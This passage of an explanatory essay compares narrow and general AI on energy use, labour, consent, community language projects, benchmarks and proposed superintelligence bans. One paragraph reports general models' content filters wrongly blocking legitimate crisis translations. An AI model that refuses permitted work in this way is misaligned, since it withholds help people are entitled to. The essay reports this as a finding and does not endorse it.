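In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2024) directly compared the energy use of narrow and general models. They ran 88 models on ten tasks, from sorting text to generating images. Eighty were task-specific, chosen from the most downloaded for each task. The other eight were multi-purpose language models, which they tested on classifying reviews as positive or negative, answering questions and summarizing. Each model processed 1,000 inputs from each dataset ten times on the same hardware while software recorded the energy used.

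The multi-purpose models generally used more energy on all three tasks. On one set of science questions, they emitted about 10 grams of carbon dioxide per 1,000 queries, against 0.3 grams for the most efficient task-specific models. The gap was smaller for summaries, at 20 to 30 grams against 4 to 10, and seemed to come mostly from the multi-purpose models' larger size. When the only sensible answers are "positive" and "negative", a classifier chooses only between those two labels, while a multi-purpose model still picks a word from its whole vocabulary.

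A task-specific model based on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, emitted 0.32 grams per 1,000 reviews, or 320 grams per million. The study's energy and emissions figures for the multi-purpose models imply about 139 grams per kWh, so a million reviews would take 320 ÷ 139 ≈ 2.3 kWh. The same steps give the other two rows.

| Model | Emissions per million reviews | Energy per million reviews | Reviews classified correctly |
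|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, adapted for this task | 0.32 kg | 2.3 kWh | 73 to 85 percent |
| Flan-T5-XL, multi-purpose | 2.66 kg | 19 kWh | 93 to 97 percent |
| BLOOMz-7B, multi-purpose | 4.67 kg | 34 kWh | 94 to 98 percent |

BLOOMz-7B uses about 15 times as much energy as BERT, but the extra 31 kWh is only about what an average American home uses in a day and costs perhaps five dollars. In return, BLOOMz-7B makes well over 100,000 fewer mistakes. Another task-specific model in the study was 92 percent accurate on all three sets of reviews, so narrow models don't have to be as inaccurate as BERT.

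Model size explains only part of the gap in emissions between multi-purpose and task-specific models. On a task similar to web search, a task-specific BERT model with about 335 million weights emitted 0.70 grams per 1,000 questions. Flan-T5-base, a multi-purpose model with only 222 million weights, emitted 2.36 grams, more than three times as much.

*Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (Zschache and Hartwig, 2025) tested traditional models and language models on a real administrative task for the German Environment Agency, sorting 378 public comments about a nuclear waste site into 14 categories. Energy use per test ranged from under 0.001 to over 1,000 watt-hours, and a small traditional model was the most accurate. But the traditional models were trained on 189 labeled comments, while the language models got no examples. An office without labeled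 comments would have to pay someone to label some before it could train a traditional model.

### One shared model or many

Luccioni and colleagues accept that training one general model for many tasks can use less energy than training a narrow model for each, but they warn that heavy use of the general model can reverse the saving.

Training a BERT model from scratch takes 1,507 kWh by Strubell and colleagues' estimate, while training BLOOMz-7B took about 59,257 kWh. If *k* organizations share BLOOMz-7B instead of each training a BERT model, they use 31.3 kWh more per million classifications. Sharing therefore uses less energy overall only until their combined classifications, in millions, reach (1,507*k* − 59,257) ÷ 31.3. For 100 organizations, that is about 2.9 billion classifications, or 29 million each. An office that sorts a few thousand letters a year would never reach that number.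 With fewer than 40 organizations, sharing uses more energy from the start. These figures are rough because the measurements come from different hardware.

Almost nobody trains BERT from scratch. Developers adapt Google's published version with a much shorter round of training, so narrow tools can also share the expensive initial training. This weakens the objection, but it also means that many narrow tools start from a fairly general model.

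*Small is Sufficient* (2025) estimates that choosing smaller models could save up to 74 percent of the energy used if users accept a loss of up to 16 percent in usefulness. But a small model that often fails can use more energy per finished task than a large one. If the small model uses a fifth of the energy per attempt but succeeds one time in ten, while the large one succeeds nine times in ten, the small model uses 1.8 times as much energy per finished task. Panigrahy and Tyagi's measure of energy per successful goal, described in *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), would account for this because it includes the energy spent on failed attempts.

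*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that generality has intrinsic costs and proposes choosing the model with the highest ratio of performance in its field to energy and money spent. Taken literally, this formula would favor classifying reviews as positive or negative by coin toss, which is right about half the time and uses almost no energy or money. Presumably the model must also meet a minimum standard, since the paper calls its aim "task-relevant sufficiency", but then the buyer has to decide what is sufficient.

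### Chatbots, agents and total use

The models in Luccioni and colleagues' study are small by today's standards, and companies publish little about their largest models. In June 2025 Altman said that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours of electricity. That August, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. A million such prompts would use 240 kWh, about 100 times the BERT figure, though most require much more than a one-word label.

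Estimates of water use differ even more. Google reported 0.26 milliliters for the median prompt, and the French company Mistral reported 45 milliliters for an answer of about a page. Much of the difference comes from Google leaving out the water that power plants use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 211 billion.

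The companies' figures also provide little information about agents. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from a commercial coding agent whose median request carried 68,000 tokens of context, compared with 750 to 1,050 for a chat query. About 93 percent of those tokens were already stored from earlier steps, so the system processed only about 5,000 new ones. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), an agent working through its steps in sequence used 63 times as much energy per output token as a server kept busy with many requests at once, partly because the chips sat idle while the agent's tools ran. The review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (November 2026) calls the energy use of agents "largely unexplored".

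The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centers of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and expected them to use about 945 TWh in 2030. OpenAI said in mid-2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. At Altman's figure for energy per prompt, those prompts would use about 0.3 TWh a year, less than a thousandth of the 2024 total. The larger loads include training, video, and much computing unrelated to AI.

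Google's data centers used 27 percent more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, despite gains in efficiency. Google's 33-fold improvement in energy efficiency per prompt saves energy overall only if the number of similar prompts rises less than 33-fold, and cheaper prompts make it worthwhile to put AI into more products. Cheap narrow models could encourage extra use in the same way.

### The data-center votes

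A global percentage also doesn't show how unevenly the burden falls. The independent monitor of PJM, the power market that covers Ohio and all or part of twelve other states, calculated that data centers had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving generating capacity for 2025–26. Households pay part of that through their electricity bills. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the national opposition to data centers back to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from xAI's data center and the lack of public oversight.

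*Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report for the election site Ballotpedia, counts 41 local measures on the November 3, 2026 ballot and finds that voters favored limits in 40. Newsweek's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) also counts 41 measures, including 21 in Ohio. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counts 45, but it relied on a different tracker, and five places had not yet posted results.

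Some reports overstated how restrictive the results were. Mother Jones wrote that voters everywhere except Harwood, North Dakota, had either banned data centers or halted all planned ones. Bonatesta counted only five full bans and 12 partial bans, some of which covered only large facilities. Ten other measures imposed milder limits or merely expressed opposition, and in the remaining 13, voters rejected a measure that favored data centers. Mother Jones also reported that nearly 80 percent of voters in Joliet, Illinois, "moved to restrict data centers", but all seven Illinois measures were non-binding. The industry then won a vote on December 1, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a project already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*).

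Few of these voters seem to have been thinking about general AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 Americans in which 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities. Asked why, 28 percent mentioned the environment and 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. In CBS News' *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election*, a Georgia woman who helped force a January vote on a local project said she thought data centers were necessary but belonged on industrial land.

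A local ban on data centers that use more than 25 megawatts also applies to those that would run only narrow AI or no AI at all. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) notes that most data-center work is ordinary cloud computing, but that AI is the main reason for new construction. Ending scaling would therefore spare some towns a data center, but so would requiring developers to pay for their own power and build away from homes. Local bans may do less to slow AI. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* claims that more than 300 bans have delayed only three developments, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, and expects 38 gigawatts to come online by 2027.

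### Data workers

The best-known labor case comes from the making of ChatGPT. In January 2023 *TIME* reported that OpenAI had hired a contractor, Sama, whose workers in Kenya labeled text for a filter that would catch violent and sexual material. Workers said they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, including descriptions of child sexual abuse, and took home $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said it expected 70 passages a shift and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour. Mophat Okinyi, one of the workers, told the *Guardian* that the reading had made him avoid people and that his wife had told him he had changed and left him.

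Later evidence suggests the problems extended beyond one contractor. In 2025 the labor-rights group Equidem interviewed 113 data labelers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines, and recorded more than 60 cases of serious harm to their mental health. Interviews can't show how common such harm is. In the United States, a 2025 survey of 160 data workers by a union and the nonprofit TechEquity found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year.

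Narrow systems also need data workers, and the filter the Kenyan workers worked on was itself a narrow classifier. But OpenAI needed that filter because it had trained a model on a large part of the web, including descriptions of abuse, and planned to offer the model to the public. Developing a program that reads X-rays doesn't require paying people to read about child abuse.

The low pay is easier to separate from a model's generality. *TIME* put the Sama contracts at about $200,000 in total, so OpenAI could have tripled the workers' wages at very little cost. That is a case for labor law and better contracts, whether the model is general or narrow.

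### Consent and copyright

In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train its models. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. But he also ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files.

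The settlement penalized Anthropic for how it got the books but didn't stop it from training on books. Anthropic had also bought and scanned millions of printed copies, and their authors weren't paid for the training and couldn't refuse it. Other judges may see fair use differently, but under Alsup's ruling a company that buys its books can train on them against an author's wishes.

Paying for data would not settle every objection to its use. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings to help revive the Māori language. Gebru says that when an American company asked to license them, Te Hiku refused because its work had to serve the Māori people first. It also objected that outsiders had beaten the language out of speakers' grandparents and now wanted to sell it back as a service. Refusing a license gave only limited protection. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper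 on web audio that included more than 1,000 hours listed as Māori, and Te Hiku also objected to that.

Companies can also build narrow products with data taken without permission. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the web for a program that only recognizes faces. But many narrow systems don't need that much data. A hospital that trains a program on its own scans can ask its patients for permission, and Te Hiku could ask the people it recorded. A company whose model has to cover every subject and language needs text from hundreds of millions of people. It could let them opt out or pay into a common fund, but it could not realistically get permission from each of them.

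## Task-specific and community-run AI projects

Gebru would replace the single model that covers everything with tools built by many small organizations, each for people it knows. In her interview with the AI Now Institute, she argues that this "frugal AI" is ordinary engineering, since nobody designs one vehicle to carry a person, a hundred people or a helicopter over both land and sea. She sees no need for chatbots, including a cheaper ChatGPT.

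Gebru's main example of the problem with "one giant model for everything" is OpenAI's speech model Whisper. Doctors use it to transcribe notes on patients, and it sometimes adds things nobody said. In one case a speaker said something about a necklace, and Whisper produced a sentence about a man killing people with a "terror knife". Gebru says older speech recognition systems got words wrong but did not invent passages. Allison Koenecke and colleagues found in 2024 that about 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts of their recordings contained invented phrases or sentences.

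Whisper does invent text, but it is an odd example of a model for everything because it only transcribes speech and translates it into English. It is narrow AI with the constrained input and defined output that Gebru asks for. It invents text because it generates a transcript one token at a time, as a language model does, and can continue fluently when the recording goes quiet. Her objection therefore applies not only to AGI but also to single-task models that cover more languages and speakers than their developers can check.

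### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, which refused to license its recordings to an American company, belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. The station went on air in 1990 to help revive te reo, the Māori language, and built an archive of native speakers, some of them born in the late 19th century. Transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so in 2016 the station began work on speech recognition. Te Hiku uses Nvidia's chips and software, and a post on Nvidia's blog, Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, describes how the station gathered recordings. Elders read phrases aloud at the station. Then, in a public campaign, more than 2,500 people signed up and recorded over 300 hours of labeled speech in ten days.

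Te Hiku collected those recordings under a *kaitiakitanga* (stewardship) license, which allows it to use them only for the benefit of Māori people. Kukutai (2024) explains in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that outside developers who want to connect to its language software must sign a binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building their own collections of Māori text and speech. The agreement can't stop a company that copies Māori audio from the web without signing anything, and New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty that would.

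Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024) report that Te Hiku's rate fell from 27 to 10 percent as its training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. They all work for Te Hiku, which wrote its own test, so these figures can't be compared directly with those for other systems.

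Te Hiku doesn't release a model just because its error rate has improved. One new version had a lower average error rate and coped better when the speaker changed during an interview, but it had begun to misspell the words of native speakers in the far north, who often pronounce "wh" as "h". For example, it turned *whakamua* ("forward") into the meaningless *haka mua*. The language specialists held the model back because it no longer represented the five tribes properly. The team suspected that 930 hours of added English speech had caused the problem, and fixed it by adding about 90 hours of recordings rich in regional accents and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages.

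*Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori* (RNZ, 2019) reports that the New Zealand government awarded Te Hiku and a local data company NZ$13 million over seven years to build Papa Reo, a language platform. Te Hiku now has a transcription service online and has worked with Hawaiian partners on synthetic voices that run on small devices. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, wants a network of small computing centers owned by Indigenous people, according to Harley's *Teaching the machines to speak* (2025). Te Hiku's funding is less certain. In March 2026 the Māori broadcasting agency was considering cuts of 25 to 30 percent that would have affected tribal radio stations, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Pressure mounts over proposed Māori media funding cuts as Government defends position* (2026). The government's budget that May included $48 million for Māori broadcasting and language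 content.

### Lesan and Masakhane

Lesan, a company founded in 2019, translates between English, Amharic and Tigrinya, a language of northern Ethiopia and Eritrea. Translation programs learn from pairs of matching sentences, and there were few Tigrinya pairs online. In 2021 the Tigrinya Wikipedia had only 217 articles. Hadgu, Aregawi and Beaudoin (2021) describe in *Lesan* how they found more pairs. They got translated books and magazines from media companies, libraries and archives, and built software to read scanned pages in the Ethiopic script. Another program matched each sentence with its translation. They also made artificial pairs for further training through back translation, in which a model translates ordinary text from one language into the other.

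Human experts chose 20 news stories and graded the translations from 0 (completely wrong) to 4 (accurate and fluent) without knowing which system produced them. The table gives the scores for single sentences.

| Direction | Best commercial rival | Lesan |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic to English | 2.58 (Google) | 2.68 |
| English to Amharic | 2.98 (Google) | 3.25 |
| Amharic to Tigrinya | 1.92 (Microsoft) | 1.94 |
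| Tigrinya to Amharic | 1.60 (Microsoft) | 1.94 |
| English to Tigrinya | 2.32 (Microsoft) | 2.33 |
| Tigrinya to English | 2.01 (Microsoft) | 2.78 |

Lesan came first in all six translation directions, but some of its leads were only 0.01 or 0.02, too small to be meaningful on a test of 20 stories. Its lead from Tigrinya to English was large. Lesan's founders ran the comparison. Google did not offer Tigrinya at the time and added it in 2022. The test is five years old, so it doesn't show how Lesan would compare with 2026 systems.

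Unlike Te Hiku, Lesan is a private company and is not accountable to tribes. It sells access to its translator, according to the startup investor Entrepreneur First. MIT Solve lists over 90,000 users and 12 million translations in an entry from the time of the Tigray war. Some users translated local reports about the war into English. Lesan became a partner of DAIR in August 2022, and its co-founder Asmelash Teka Hadgu is a fellow there, so Gebru is praising a collaborator. The company has since moved into speech recognition for languages of the Horn of Africa.

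Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in Zulu, is a network of African researchers and volunteers, many without formal training in the field. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) credits Masakhane with data sets and translation systems for over 30 African languages. Members chose languages they spoke, trained models with shared code and published the results. Native speakers judged the output for about a third of the languages. Translation quality varied widely.

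Masakhane's early models relied heavily on a collection of texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses, one of the few sources with matching sentences in so many African languages. The church's website did not allow this use, and the church refused permission when the researchers asked. A community project can run into the same consent problem as OpenAI when the only available data belong to someone else. Masakhane later set up a hub to pay for new data, and in 2025 Google's charitable arm gave it $3 million.

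### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best argument for narrow systems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold compares a protein's sequence with related ones from other organisms, predicts where its atoms will be, and estimates how accurate each part of the prediction is. In a 2020 contest that tested predictions against unpublished laboratory results, its median error was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. By 2022 its developers had published predictions for about 200 million proteins, and two of them shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

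AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has the kind of well-defined task Gebru favors, but it was built by DeepMind, whose founders set out to build AGI. Google was paying for researchers and computers that few universities could match, partly in the hope of reaching AGI. A defender of AGI can fairly count AlphaFold as a product of that pursuit, but two facts weaken the case. In 2021, after DeepMind had outlined its method, David Baker's university laboratory published a program that came close to AlphaFold's accuracy. AlphaFold also didn't need a general model. It learned from about 170,000 structures in a public database that scientists had been filling since 1971. Few other sciences have a comparable database, so the shortage of good data may limit narrow systems more than the lack of an AGI company does.

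### Why broader models often win

Specialized programs often lose to general ones, even though their developers can spend all their effort on one task. This is partly because skills transfer between tasks. A network that has learned several languages already represents much of what sentences mean, so it needs fewer examples to learn another, especially a related one. Scale also helps, because a large company can spread the cost of an enormous model over thousands of uses. An improvement in the model's reasoning may help with all of them, whereas the makers of a legal tool and a medical tool would each have to pay for that improvement separately.

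Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, named this pattern in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, did well for a while, and then lost to simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power. Companies often cite the essay to support building large general models. But Sutton was writing about general methods, and two of his main examples are chess and Go programs that can do nothing else. Someone can fully accept his lesson and still use learning and large computers to build only narrow systems. AlphaFold also learned from data, although its designers built in a fair amount of knowledge about proteins.

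In mathematics, a general model caught up with specialized programs in about a year. In July 2024, two specialized Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the programs took up to three days on some of them. A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 on a different set of problems, working in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit.

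In chess, specialized programs were still far stronger than general models in August 2025, when OpenAI's o3 won a tournament for general models. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, roughly the level of a casual club player, while the best chess engines are rated above 3,500. Chess engines can search millions of positions, and training on text about chess doesn't replace that search. General models seem most likely to overtake specialized ones on tasks that resemble the text they were trained on.

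### Tests on languages with little data

The same reasoning suggests that general models should do worst in languages with little text or audio online, and recent tests mostly support this. They also show that "specialized" can mean several things. Meta's speech model in *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) covers more than 1,600 languages but only transcribes speech. In *WaxalNet* (2026), which used spontaneous speech in 19 African languages, the best model that covered all 19 without extra training was an Omnilingual model, with an average word error rate of 52.3 percent. Another Omnilingual model reached 31.5 percent after training on local recordings. Local training lowered the error rate by 48.5 points in Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language, but in Lingala it did no better than the best model without extra training.

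Transfer evidently requires some training data in the target language. Whisper was not trained on Bambara, a language of Mali, and *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) found that every version of Whisper had a word error rate above 100 percent because it produced so many extra words. Meta's models, which had been trained on a little Bambara, did much better. Models that two groups, Djelia and RobotsMali, had adapted for Bambara outperformed all of these.

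*Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a test of speech recognition models on Ghanaian speech about adolescent health. Google's Gemma 4, a general model, had a word error rate of 56 to 64 percent, which was competitive with models trained for each language, though it got more individual letters wrong. With more than half the words wrong, none of these models would be safe to use in a clinic. The specialized models were also useless outside their own language, with error rates above 95 percent.

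Translation by general models is just as uneven. Native speakers in Adjovi and colleagues' study rated translations by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 in Hausa, which has 58 million speakers. In Fongbe, which has 2.3 million speakers, the same models scored 1.0 to 2.2. Only three people per language rated the translations, which covered 50 sentences, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

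A specialized Fongbe translator from 2021 scored 44.8 on BLEU, a measure of how closely the wording matches a reference translation, while the best general model in the newer study scored 7.2. This comparison overstates the specialized system's advantage, because the two studies used different test sentences and some of the newer study's reference translations were mistakenly in Chinese.

Some newer general models may be closing the gap. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash an average quality score of 91.0 in well-resourced languages and 75.4 in African and South American ones. The next best model scored 43.7 in the latter group. A clinic that chose its translation model from an overall ranking could easily pick one that fails in its patients' language.

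Local training doesn't guarantee the best results. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) greatly improved a model by adapting it to 31 African languages, but the adapted model scored 24.65 on BLEU in Kinyarwanda, against 70.27 for Google Translate. Google Translate is also a specialized service, but it has far more data. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that the strongest system was No Language Left Behind (NLLB), a translation model Meta released in 2022, and recommends it as the default for languages with little data.

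Specialized programs can have advantages besides accuracy. When *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) tested general models as translators, OpenAI's content filters wrongly blocked some translations. Companies have good reasons to filter chatbots, but a translator in an epidemic has to pass on unpleasant sentences. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) found that general models handled African accents in English well but had trouble with specialist names. It also found that models trained on African speech were about as accurate and responded faster. The team works for Intron Health, which sells such software.

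### Adapting a large company's model

Many of the best local systems in these tests are versions of models that large companies built. *AfriNLLB* (2026) is a version of Meta's NLLB with parts of the network removed and the weights stored less precisely, so that it can run on cheaper computers. It translates 15 language pairs. A community that adapts a model can still choose the training data, run the tests and decide when to release the result.

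Whether a project that adapts an existing model abandons AGI depends on that model. NLLB only translates, and Meta could have built it without wanting AGI. A developer who adapts it still depends on a large company's money, which is a problem for Gebru but not for someone who only wants to prevent AGI. Gemma 4 is a general model. Developers who adapt it could keep using the copies they already had if companies stopped at today's level, but they would have to start again from something like Omnilingual if governments or companies withdrew existing general models.

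The large company also keeps some control over how its model is used. Meta's license for NLLB forbids commercial use, so Lesan couldn't sell translations made with it. A community that adapts Whisper gets a model trained on recordings that people never agreed to share. Te Hiku avoided this by collecting its own recordings. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, though, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that one model transcribing many languages was "ground-breaking".

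In another arrangement, a company keeps control of the model while a language's speakers keep authority over its words. In 2017 a campaign by New Zealand's Māori Language Commission, Vodafone and Google collected more than 67,000 place names for a pronunciation app. Waatea News (2022) reported that Google then said its voice software couldn't recognize te reo. In 2026 Google Maps began pronouncing Māori names for cities and towns, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026). The commission is the guardian of the word list and takes corrections from the public. Drivers get better directions, but the commission has no say over the rest of Google's AI.

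### What happens to small developers

Gebru and Torres's paper mentions one startup that lost investors because of big companies' claims. In the AI Now Institute interview, Gebru describes a wider pattern. She says that when Meta announced that NLLB covered 200 languages, 55 of them African, some investors told small African language companies to close. She also says that people at OpenAI told such companies they would soon be out of business and should sell their data for very little. Potential customers asked the companies to come back when they covered more languages. This gave a company that knew Ethiopia well a reason to claim it could serve all of Africa, the kind of claim Gebru wants developers to stop making.

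Her evidence is what a few organizations she works with told her. But the economic problem she describes is plausible, since an investor who doesn't speak Tigrinya can't easily tell whether a model handles it well. The announcements have also grown. Meta followed its speech model with *Omnilingual MT* (2026), on translation for 1,600 languages. But listing a language doesn't mean a model works in it, and *AfriVox-v2* (2026) notes that models often produce nearly unintelligible transcripts of African languages they officially support.

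The investors may still have been reasonable. They had to guess who would be ahead in five years, and a small company can lose its market even if a larger competitor's first version is bad. Lesan led Google by only 0.1 points when translating Amharic into English. A specialized company is safer if it has something larger competitors can't easily copy, such as private recordings, a customer's trust or the right to decide how its language should sound.

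Gebru proposes a federation in which small organizations would share data and offer customers a single way to use all their languages. DAIR is also building its own computing cluster to share with its peers. Gebru says it will cost $400,000, while renting the equivalent from a cloud company would cost almost $2 million a year. At those prices, the cluster would pay for itself in about ten weeks of full use, ignoring electricity and staff. It would take longer if the machines often sat idle, which is a good reason to share them.

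Groups that shared computers and customers would each still need someone to pay for recordings and transcription. New Zealand's government funded Te Hiku for seven years, and the country's founding treaty recognizes Māori authority over their treasures. Most small languages have no such backer, and the alternative is often a technology company. A team at the University of Waikato built a synthetic voice in a regional Māori dialect as a step toward "sovereign AI", according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026). The team could move quickly because Google had sent it an unsolicited award with no conditions.

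## Bills and treaties to ban or license advanced AI

In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The sponsors wrote them for the most powerful systems, so small developers such as Te Hiku and Lesan would have little to fear. The bills combine three kinds of rule. A ban permanently forbids a kind of system, so a developer has to work out during training whether it is getting close to building one. A moratorium makes the developer stop until some condition is met. A license lets the developer go ahead only after giving an authority evidence that the system is acceptable, and the authority can refuse.

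The condition for lifting a moratorium matters as much as the moratorium itself. The 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months, which a company could wait out. Senator Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction of new data centers until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from AI. That would give the industry a reason to want a law, preferably a weak one. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence set harder conditions, scientific consensus and public support. It may never be possible to meet them, which would make the prohibition permanent.

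### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would permanently prohibit anyone in the United States from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, which it defines partly by comparison with human ability and partly by the power to destroy or disempower humanity. Casar said in a press release that it would also immediately halt some other capabilities, such as developing biochemical weapons or building new AI in place of human developers (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*).

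The second part is a moratorium that would immediately stop work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Work could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This condition is easier to check than scientific consensus, but politicians control it. A president who opposed the pause could hire quickly and issue minimal rules, while members of Congress who supported it could prolong it by refusing to fund the department.

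After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and each model would need approval before deployment. The department would look for dangerous capabilities throughout a system's life and supervise their removal. It could also order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

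Those orders would be of little use once a company had published a model's weights. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on December 1 Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, unveiled Ergo, a model that anyone can download and modify. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so Ergo would cross the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations if Amazon trained it on more than about 30 trillion tokens (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 55 billion)). Approval before release would then be the only effective check, since nobody could recall the copies.

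In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page bill summary, Sanders and Casar propose prison terms of up to 20 years for people who recklessly break the proposed law. They compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty" and could lose their authorization to operate and any intellectual property connected with the violation. The United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to prevent other countries from developing it.

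Some employees of the companies the bill would restrict support it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz thought the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

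### The bill's prospects after the midterms

Both versions were still in committee after the November elections. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers and that Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona then called for the same pause, regulation and permanent ban. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

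A Democratic majority would make hearings and votes easier to get, but it wouldn't be enough to make the bill law. President Trump has resisted broad federal oversight of AI and could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats may also be divided, since possible presidential candidates such as Governor Wes Moore of Maryland have been releasing their own AI plans.

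In a speech on the Senate floor on December 2, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and asked for a pause on advanced systems and a ban on superintelligence. He said that 81 percent of Americans think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He also said that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to halt or limit data centers. Bonatesta and Landes both give lower counts, and the votes were about local buildings. A Politico poll cited in Giella (2026), *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, is better evidence for his position on superintelligence. About two-thirds of Americans polled saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, though they could still prefer a milder law.

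Sanders compared AI companies to a restaurant that the health department would shut down for making its customers sick. The comparison fits the licensing part of his bill better than the ban, because a restaurant can reopen when it passes an inspection.

### The UK bill and its "precursors"

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the House of Commons on September 8, 2026. Miotti's group, ControlAI, drafted it. A ControlAI draft from earlier that year would ban systems that could seriously damage national security by defeating or getting around the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. The version Sobel presented may differ in places.

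It would be too late to enforce such a ban after someone had built the system, so most of the draft deals with three kinds of "precursor".

| Precursor | What the draft lists | Duty | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity for AI | The main suppliers keep a register of who gets how much and, if they know, for what purpose | A civil penalty in proportion to the failure |
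| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers take precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid material improvements | A fine that ministers would set |
| Accelerants | AI research and development that AI systems largely direct | Nobody may pursue it | Up to life in prison, or for a company, a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |

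Under the last rule, a coding agent could run an experiment if a researcher had approved the experiment's aims and methods, but developers could not set up agents to choose and carry out research on their own. Amodei's proposal would let a company do such work after a waiting period, but the draft would make it a crime even then.

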